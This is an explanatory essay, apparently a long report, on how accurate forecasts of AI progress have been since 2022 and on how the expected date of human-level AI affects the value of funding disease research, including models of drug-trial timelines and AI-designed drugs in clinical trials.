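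Nobody can score those dates yet. But 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had short deadlines that have now passed. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions concerned tests of AI: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), questions about long passages of text (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

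| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more every time. The four results aren't independent, since better language models raised all four scores together. Counted as a single result, they favor the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by somewhere between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios, which would be valid only if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

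The superforecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly better than the rule. This is some evidence in favor of extrapolating trends, as METR and others do, although many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suit such a rule.

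Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

### Forecasts by people who expected AI soon

Around the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year. Of the 421 people who answered, most were early in their careers and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI helped score the answers. The first test below measures performance on machine-learning research problems, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts. The others measure software repair, hacking, everyday computer use and hard mathematics.

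| Test | Best score, end of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

These readers predicted well. They underestimated progress on hacking and computer use, overestimated it on software repair, and were almost exactly right on the other two.

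The forecasters did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also underestimated AI on the survey question closest to medicine, giving only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give much practical help to someone with only basic training in biology.

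*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though the person who wrote that also helped write *AI 2027*.

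In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers with what had happened. They found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Software repair was well behind, with the best model scoring 74.5% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was also lower than the scenario required, mainly because they had since revised down their estimate of the speedup in early 2025.

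The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by type before averaging, while averaging them individually gives 75%. METR's time horizons were increasing at 104% of the pace in the group's central model but 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error.

By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The group had more data by then, but it had also dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, for which the scenario had predicted too much progress, so part of the rise may come from the change of method. Some of the scenario's other predictions for mid-2026 had failed. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as far as the group could tell, and American companies had not secured themselves against major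 criminal hackers. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario. The authors graded their own work throughout, but they published a spreadsheet that anyone can check.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In October 2026 Todd compared how well the main groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though just slightly. Someone who expected the company heads' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

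Todd's own forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July.

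He thinks part of his mistake was arithmetical. When a score grows by a constant multiple, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He had treated the step from 2% to 4% more like going from 10% to 12%.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The AI researchers' median forecast for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, nearly three decades too late. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the researchers answered, and Levent Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. Todd had given something like this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted progress of this kind, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". LEAP's experts were closer than the researchers. Wladawsky-Berger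 (2025) reports that even their most sceptical quarter gave a 30% chance to AI solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, by 2040, while the top quarter gave 81%.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because it would take insight and not just "grind", their word for steady work and money. They were right that nobody could predict the date, but AI seems to have got there partly by grinding, which makes it harder to know in advance which problems need an insight.

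The panel was still underestimating the pace of AI progress in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. By then the superforecasters expected both reliable coding and AGI sooner than the experts did, so adjusting their forecasts because they underestimated progress in 2022 may no longer be appropriate.

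AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges the company heads more harshly than Todd does. It lists five famous predictions whose dates have passed, four of which failed. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. But the site names no author, and it selects the most publicized predictions, which are probably wrong more often than less publicized ones.

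The site's fourth failed prediction matters most to medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that "people should stop training radiologists now". The site marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Hinton's prediction was about ability, so employment figures don't settle whether he was right about the machines. His advice was still bad, because there is now a shortage of radiologists, which medical schools would have made worse by following it.

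Forecasts about the economy have held up better than those about AI's abilities. Todd expected most of the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. It is too early to judge forecasts that look slightly further ahead. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Tetlock and several co-authors (2026) found that economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. But the median person in each group expected economic growth of only 2.5% a year, not far above the usual official forecast of 2%.

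The accurate GDP forecasts don't help much in choosing between early and late dates for human-level AI. Even people who expected superintelligence in 2027 could agree that the economy would look fairly normal in 2026.

### Why a missed benchmark doesn't give a date

If forecasters keep expecting AI to take four times as long as it does, the wait they predict for AGI may also be four times too long. The LEAP experts' overall date for AGI was about 2057, 31 years after they answered. The table divides those 31 years by the size of several past forecasting errors.

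| Forecast | Actual speed compared with forecast | AGI date after the same correction |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers on a famous mathematics problem | about 17 times as fast | 2028 |
| Todd on a near-perfect FrontierMath score | about 4 times as fast | 2034 |
| AI Digest's readers on FrontierMath in 2025 | as forecast | 2057 |
| *AI 2027*, at 75% of its pace | three-quarters as fast | 2067 |

The corrected dates span four decades, and the first three come from forecasts about mathematics. Choosing between the dates requires knowing which of these forecasts AGI most resembles. The mathematical ones are probably a poor match, because a computer can check a proof, while LEAP's definition of AGI includes a lot of work that no computer can check.

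A broad milestone also isn't reached until its last part is. Suppose someone expects AI to match people at programming in 2032, at mathematics in 2035 and at managing long, messy projects in 2050 (invented dates). If programming and mathematics both arrive in 2026, the forecaster was badly wrong about two of the three skills, but the date for all three is still 2050. That date moves earlier only if the early arrivals are also evidence that AI will manage projects sooner, or if AI that can program and do mathematics helps researchers solve the remaining problem, as people who expect AI to speed up its own development believe it will.

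Two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil's dates were later because he thought benchmarks were a poorer guide to what AI could do in real work, not because he expected slower progress on them. A year of high scores could therefore pass without changing his view. Revenue is harder for him to dismiss, since customers pay for AI that they find useful, and it has exceeded even the forecasts of people who expected AGI soon. But an AI company can earn a great deal from programming alone, so high revenue doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do other kinds of work.

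A funder also cannot rely on short-run accuracy to choose whose long-run dates to adopt. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 results no better than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views about the risks of the coming century. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. The only AGI forecasts that have resolved are those, like Simon's, that failed.

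Since 2022, people who underestimated AI on tests with checkable answers have far outnumbered those who overestimated it, so results on such tests will probably come sooner than cautious forecasts suggest. The exceptions, such as software repair in 2025, are few. The errors since 2022 are a reason to give early dates for human-level AI more weight than forecasters gave them in 2022, but Simon's mistake is a reason not to rule out later dates.

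The tournament asked whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%, so if he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, the result will be only weak evidence for the superforecasters, because the experts also gave that outcome a 91% chance. The laboratory that wants money for an Alzheimer's treatment due in 2040 needs an answer before the question closes.

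## What AI is doing for disease research

A new drug usually takes ten to fifteen years to develop, so an Alzheimer's treatment that a laboratory starts on now could take until 2040. AI has shortened the early stage, when scientists look for a molecule worth testing, but it has done much less to shorten the later stage, when doctors test the molecule on people. As of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

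### From a target to an approved drug

Scientists first choose a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in the disease. They look for a molecule that blocks the target or changes how it behaves, improve that molecule, and test it on cells and animals. If it looks safe and useful, a company tests it on people in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's typical figures.

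| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 6% to 7%, so about 15 of every 16 drugs that enter trials fail. After a drug gets through phase 3, the company applies to the FDA, which takes months more to decide.

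Failed drugs add to the cost of each approved one. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) cites a Tufts University estimate of $2.6 billion per approved drug. The charity Médecins Sans Frontières rejects that figure and says non-profit developers have developed drugs for $186 million or less each, including the cost of failures.

### What faster discovery would save

Suppose discovery and laboratory work take five years, and trials and approval take another seven. If AI cuts the first five years to one, the total falls from twelve years to eight, and a project that starts in 2028 finishes in 2036 instead of 2040. The whole project is only 1.5 times as fast, even though discovery and laboratory work are five times as fast. If they were instant, trials and approval would still take seven years.

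That calculation describes a drug that works, and most don't. To include the failures, imagine a team that develops one candidate at a time and goes back to the beginning whenever one fails. Say the seven years consist of one in phase 1, two in phase 2, three in phase 3 and one waiting for approval (an invented split). Using the FDA's pass rates, with the midpoint for phase 3, and assuming the FDA approves everything that passes, the average candidate takes up

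5 + 1 + (0.70 × 2) + (0.23 × 3) + (0.06 × 1) ≈ 8.2 years

because many candidates fail before the long trials begin. Dividing by the 6.4% chance that a candidate succeeds gives 128 years of one team's work for each approved drug. Ten such teams would produce a drug about every 13 years.

| What AI changes | Years for a drug that succeeds | Team-years per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 128 |
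| Discovery takes one year instead of five | 8 | 65 |
| Twice as many candidates pass phase 2 | 12 | 70 |
| Trials and approval take half as long | 8.5 | 104 |
| All of these | 4.5 | 23 |

Faster discovery helps more than the fall from twelve years to eight suggests, because the team has to repeat discovery after every failure. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate would let the same teams produce nearly twice as many drugs, though no single drug would reach patients sooner.

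The table probably overstates the benefit of faster discovery, because real teams keep backup molecules and don't start again from nothing. It also counts every year equally, even though trials account for roughly 80% of development costs, according to Tufts figures that IntuitionLabs cites. Funders would therefore gain more from fewer late failures than the table shows.

### AI-designed drugs in human trials

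These drugs are hard to count because "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning. A company might use AI to choose the target, to design the molecule, or to find a new use for an old drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) notes that the FDA's approval records don't show whether a company used AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Boston Consulting Group had counted 75 such drugs and vaccines in trials, and that the industry had attracted more than $18 billion. The table lists some of the best known.

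| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Part of the search for the molecule | Passed phase 3; FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs) | Target and molecule | In phase 3 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improvements to an antibody | In phase 3 |
| REC-4881 | An inherited disease that causes precancerous polyps | A new use for an existing compound | Reduced polyps by a median of 43% in an early trial |
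| BEN-2293 | Eczema | A candidate from an AI platform | Failed in phase 2 |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identification of the candidate | Failed to get beyond phase 1 |
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Design of the molecule | Dropped after phase 1 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on a placebo. It then beat Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reported in June in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. In *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), pharmaphorum expects the FDA's decision in mid-March.

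Calling zasocitinib the first AI drug would stretch the term, though many people will call it that if the FDA approves it. Nimbus Therapeutics found the molecule using physics simulations of how molecules bind, combined with machine learning. AI didn't find the target, and Sotyktu, which acts on the same target, won approval in 2022. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The drug's timeline looks a lot like the twelve-year example. Work began around 2016, Nimbus had the compound in 2020, and the FDA's decision will come about seven years after that.

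Rentosertib is a better test of AI, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The company says it went from a target to a candidate ready for trials in 18 to 30 months, compared with six to eight years for a conventional programme. The phase 2 results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, were encouraging. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on the placebo. But the trial had only 71 patients, split among several groups, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

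The phase 3 trial, which began in September 2026, should provide firmer evidence. It will give about 320 patients in China a year of treatment, and the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. PharmaVoice reports that people with this disease typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs, so many patients diagnosed this winter will die before rentosertib could reach them.

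Each patient needs only a year of treatment, so much of the three-year wait is probably spent finding patients. Recruitment is also slow for the asthma drug GB-0895, whose two phase 3 trials need 1,572 people. The company expects to finish enrolling them in the first half of 2028, more than two years after it began. AI might speed up recruitment even if it doesn't discover anything. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, thinks trial design and recruitment may be AI's most valuable use over the next two years, and cites McKinsey on trials that finished over 12 months sooner. A 12-month saving would cut the seven years of trials in the twelve-year example to six.

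### Success rates against the industry norm

The most quoted comparison is a 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today*. According to IntuitionLabs' summary, AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1 80% to 90% of the time, against an industry norm of 40% to 65%. In phase 2 they passed about 40% of the time, no better than the norm. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that a drug's chance of passing all the phases would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%.

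That near-doubling depends heavily on the baseline used. The FDA says about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1. Compared with that, an 85% pass rate would produce only about a fifth more approved drugs, if nothing else changed. The sample was also small, with 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in development. Only 24 drugs in the whole group had a target found by AI, so most of the AI-designed molecules acted on targets chosen by people, and familiar targets may be safer. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a drug can pass it even if it does nothing for the disease.

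But we can learn little from these results about the AI of 2026, because the drugs now in late trials came from much older systems. Anthropic says its model Claude Fable 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and, working without human help, produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. These are the company's own figures, and nobody has yet tried the candidates in patients. If they take as long as zasocitinib did, they will reach the FDA in about 2033.

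### Amodei's compressed century

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects AI to do much more than design molecules. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine would happen within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. They would plan experiments and run them through laboratory robots or by directing human staff.

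Amodei bases his argument on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, has driven more than half of all progress in the field. One example is CRISPR. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry the CRISPR system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few scientists also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or money. Amodei thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of very able AIs could work on many at once and make them ten times as often.

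He doesn't expect a hundredfold speedup, because he sees several limits that intelligence can't simply remove:

- Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Good data is often missing, and cleverness doesn't replace it.
- Living things are so complex that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part.
- Laws, regulators and people's habits slow things down, including the rules for clinical trials.
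- The laws of physics can't be changed at all.

He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

Trials are the hardest part to fit in. Amodei argues that they take so long mostly because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (size of the drug's effect)²

so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. Amodei thinks that much better drugs could get from start to finish in about a year each, which would leave time for a few attempts.

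Amodei's forecast depends on the speed of clinical trials as much as on what AI can discover. If each round of trials takes seven years, a decade allows for only one round, with no time to act on the results. COVID-19 vaccines could be tested unusually quickly, partly because infections were so common that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people within months. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait for healthy people to decline. A stronger drug can be tested on fewer volunteers, but the disease still takes as long to develop. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models or simulations will replace some of this waiting. A blood test that reliably predicted later dementia would also do so, but researchers would need long studies to show that the test was reliable.

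Some of Amodei's targets go beyond a century of normal progress. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall by 87% in a century and take about 148 years to fall by 95%. Part of the past decline came from people smoking less, which faster laboratory work wouldn't repeat. Amodei says his list will almost certainly be wrong in its details. He expects Alzheimer's to become preventable but warns that existing damage may be very hard to reverse.

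### Whether intelligence is what medicine lacks

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, an essay from March 2026, the physician Emilia Javorsky responds to claims like Amodei's. She asks whether a shortage of intelligence causes each obstacle, and thinks that for cancer it mostly doesn't. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she sees the complexity of biology, poor data and badly aligned incentives as bigger obstacles. She says that today's AI already fills real gaps in drug development, but disputes that companies need to build superintelligence to cure cancer.

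Both writers have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company sells AI, and Javorsky works for the institute that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Others in the field describe much the same obstacles. An article in ProMarket argues that drugs fail because either the molecule or the biological idea behind it is wrong, and that AI has largely solved the first problem but barely helped with the second. This fits the trial record so far, in which AI-designed drugs do well on safety but no better than other drugs on efficacy. Derek Lowe, a chemist at Novartis, also blames most failures on badly chosen targets and unexpected toxicity in people. *AI can unlock cancer’s complexities* (Zhou, 2026) contrasts the huge shared collections of text behind language models with cancer research, where each laboratory tends to keep its own dataset. Zhou heads the Cancer Research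 Institute, which funds such work.

Amodei and Javorsky list similar limits and disagree mainly about whether AI can get around them. An AI that can run a laboratory can produce some of the missing data, but it can't make two hospitals share their patients' records or make a company test an old, cheap drug that nobody can patent. The history of CRISPR supports Amodei, since biologists had the facts for 25 years before they thought of using it to edit genes. But researchers have to test an idea about Alzheimer's in people, whereas they can show that a gene-editing tool works in a dish of cells.

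The drug rentosertib may provide some evidence before 2030 on whether AI can produce the kind of good biological ideas that ProMarket says it lacks. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked the drug's target to fibrosis before the AI did. If the drug works in phase 3, AI will have produced at least one such idea. A failure won't prove much, because most drugs fail in phase 3.

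### What scientists report and what they expect

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect if AI speeds up thinking and writing more than experiments. Seven hours is about 18% of a 40-hour week, which is a useful saving but far from a tenfold increase in the rate of discovery.

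Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of respondents to OpenAI's November 2026 survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The figure comes from a question that asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Nearly all thought AI would bring it forward, 72% by at least three years and 22% by seven to ten.

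This shows only what these scientists expect. They had applied for extra access to ChatGPT and then chosen to answer a survey about AI, so they probably think more highly of AI than most of their colleagues. Their fields ranged from biology to mathematics and physics, and many of the discoveries they had in mind would not be treatments. They also used ChatGPT for more modest work than Amodei envisions. More than half of the average scientist's research messages concerned reading and writing, and only 0.4% asked the AI to carry out a piece of research from start to finish.

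### Forecasts of deaths and life expectancy

In Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, forecasters on the LEAP panel predicted health outcomes if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The table gives the experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
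|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria | 2.5 million | 1.65 million in 2050 | 500,000 in 2050 |
| US life expectancy | 79 | 85 in 2100 | 95 in 2100 |

The difference is more than a million deaths a year. AI may not account for all of it, because a world where AI advances quickly may also differ in other ways, such as being richer or more peaceful.

The experts' life expectancy forecasts fall far short of a compressed century. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023. The experts expect it to rise by 16 years in the next 77 if AI progress is rapid, which is slightly faster than before. If progress is slow, they expect less than half the earlier pace. Amodei suggests that lifespans could double to 150 within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. The panel's rapid scenario may describe weaker AI than he has in mind, but that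 seems unlikely to account for a gap of 55 years.

Many forecasters doubted that new treatments from AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. They attributed the high death tolls to poverty and inadequate health systems. Existing drugs can cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria and keep people with HIV alive for decades. A well-equipped clinic could have prevented or treated the disease in most of the 2.5 million people who died, so better delivery of care could save many lives without any new discovery.

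Several forecasters thought AI might reduce these deaths by making poor countries richer. The panel's growth forecasts only modestly support this. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% in recent decades. For developing economies the figure is close to 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. An economy growing at that rate doubles in 12 years, which could pay for a lot of clinics and nurses. But on these forecasts, most of the extra growth from AI would be in countries where few people die of malaria.

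## How the date of human-level AI changes the value of disease research

Some people argue that donors should fund disease research first because human-level AI is a long way off and patients are dying now. Others would rather wait because they expect AI to find the same cures soon at a fraction of the cost, which would make spending millions on a cure today wasteful. Both arguments depend on when human-level AI will arrive, but each also needs other assumptions, some of which are easier to check than the date.

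### What each side has to assume

The weakest assumption in the case for disease research is that human-level AI is far off. It may be, but the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it will probably come before 2029.

New laboratory projects will come too late for most patients who are dying now, so their plight is mostly a reason to deliver treatments that already exist.

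The case for waiting depends on more assumptions than the case for funding disease research now. Human-level AI has to arrive soon and find the cure, the cure has to reach patients quickly, and the money has to be spent on something better in the meantime.

In *Solving aging* (2024), David Wood doubts that intelligence alone can find cures. He considers the strongest example against his view, AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It played itself 4.9 million times in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero could learn from games against itself because it knew all the rules of Go, but nobody knows all the rules of the human body. Wood points out that the only way to learn which gene sits on which chromosome is to look. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program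 that won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned from the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had been filling since 1971.

Dario Amodei's answer is that AI could run the experiments itself, but many of them would still take years.

Wood also lists three ways waiting could go wrong: AI progress could stall, AI could cause a catastrophe, or governments could block it. In each case, donors would have withheld money from medical research for no benefit. But Wood is too optimistic about his own alternative. He thinks it is "pretty straightforward" to solve aging without superintelligence by repairing damage in the body. He helps lead a foundation that tests combinations of such repairs on mice, but nobody has shown that they would work in people.

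In a 2025 post titled *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, a writer on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out where money and time do the most good) asked why anyone should spend money on problems that superintelligence will probably solve, if it is coming and will share human values. One reader replied that even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and end all disease, many children would die of malaria first. The writer agreed, and explained that the real worry was that AI might go badly, so the money should go to AI safety work. That is a separate argument, because expecting AI to cure diseases is a reason to do less disease research that takes a long time to pay off, while fearing a catastrophe is a reason to do more safety work, even for someone who thinks AI will never cure anything.

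Others would save their money because they expect AI to change the world so much that no plan made today will survive. People have felt this way about a technology before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human life extinct, civilization in ruins or a single government ruling the world. None of these happened, and a malaria charity that had stopped work in 1951 to wait for the outcome would have been idle for fifty years.

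The argument for leaving cures to AI doesn't apply to AI safety work, which has to be done before the systems it is meant to make safe arrive. Safety work is therefore favored over slow disease research if human-level AI arrives early, but how much an early arrival lowers the value of disease research depends on the project.

### A project that takes 15 years

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps here. Suppose a project will produce a cure in 15 years, or about 2041. Without the project, AI will produce the cure 10 years after human-level AI arrives, or scientists will find it without such AI in 40 years, whichever is sooner. If A is the number of years until human-level AI, the project brings the cure forward by

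(the smaller of A + 10 and 40) − 15 years

or by nothing if that number is negative.

| Human-level AI arrives in | Cure without the project | Years gained | Chance (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Year 13 | 0 | 40% |
| 24 years | Year 34 | 19 | 40% |
| 100 years | Year 40 | 25 | 20% |

On average the project gains 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 19 + 0.2 × 25 = 12.6 years. Without human-level AI it would gain 25 years, so the prospect of AI removes about half its value.

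The 10-year lag is a guess, as are the chances. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly seven and a half years, so a 10-year lag leaves AI two or three years to find the drug. The lag might be 20 years if the first drug failed and AI had to start again, or two years if Amodei is right that very good drugs could get through trials in about a year. The table gives the average gain for each lag and three sets of chances.

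| Lag after human-level AI | Early AI likely (70%, 20%, 10%) | As above (40%, 40%, 20%) | Late AI likely (20%, 40%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.7 | 9.4 | 14.4 |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| 20 years | 13.1 | 18.2 | 21.6 |

The lag between human-level AI and cures matters about as much as the date AI arrives. Someone who sees a 70% chance of AI within three years, but expects cures to take another 20, should value the project slightly more than someone who puts that chance at 40% and expects cures 10 years after AI. Two people who argue about when AI will arrive may therefore actually disagree about how long clinical trials will take.

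The early date contributes none of the 12.6 years. Two projects like this one would both be worth nothing if AI arrived in three years, so a funder choosing between them can ignore that possibility and pick the one that does more good if AI comes late.

The model leaves out the chance that the project fails. Most projects do, but that lowers the gain at every date by the same proportion, so the share lost to AI stays at about half. The model also leaves out any value that unfinished work may have. If three years of the project's results let an AI find the cure one year sooner, the 0 in the first row becomes 1 and the average rises to 13. Finally, it leaves out the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, after which an early cure might help nobody.

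### Bednets, quick research and slow research

Insecticide-treated bednets last about three years. A net hung this month will wear out before AI could deliver a malaria cure, even in the model's earliest case, so it prevents as many infections whether AI arrives in 2029 or 2126. A staff member of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for such nets, wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that timelines don't matter to the charity's daily work. The charity does follow new vaccines and insecticides closely. If AI arrives early, a net could even be more valuable, since a child it saves from malaria in 2027 might live to benefit from what AI finds later.

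Some benefits of delivery come decades later, such as the higher wages that children may earn as adults because they were healthier. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence, has discounted future benefits by 4% a year. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* criticizes it for including only 1.4 percentage points for events that radically change the world. At 4%, a benefit due in 20 years counts for 46% of its full value. The LEAP experts' 40% chance by 2050 is equivalent to about 2.1% a year, and replacing the 1.4 points with that figure would lower the benefit's value from 46% to 40%. Using a yearly chance of 10% instead would lower it to 9%. GiveWell's rate was therefore close to the one implied by the LEAP experts' forecast, but far below the one implied by expecting AI within a few years.

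The value of a research project depends on when its benefits arrive and how long the world would otherwise have waited for them. The table uses the model's 10-year lag and its original chances.

| Project's cure | Cure without the project or AI | Average years gained | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 100% |
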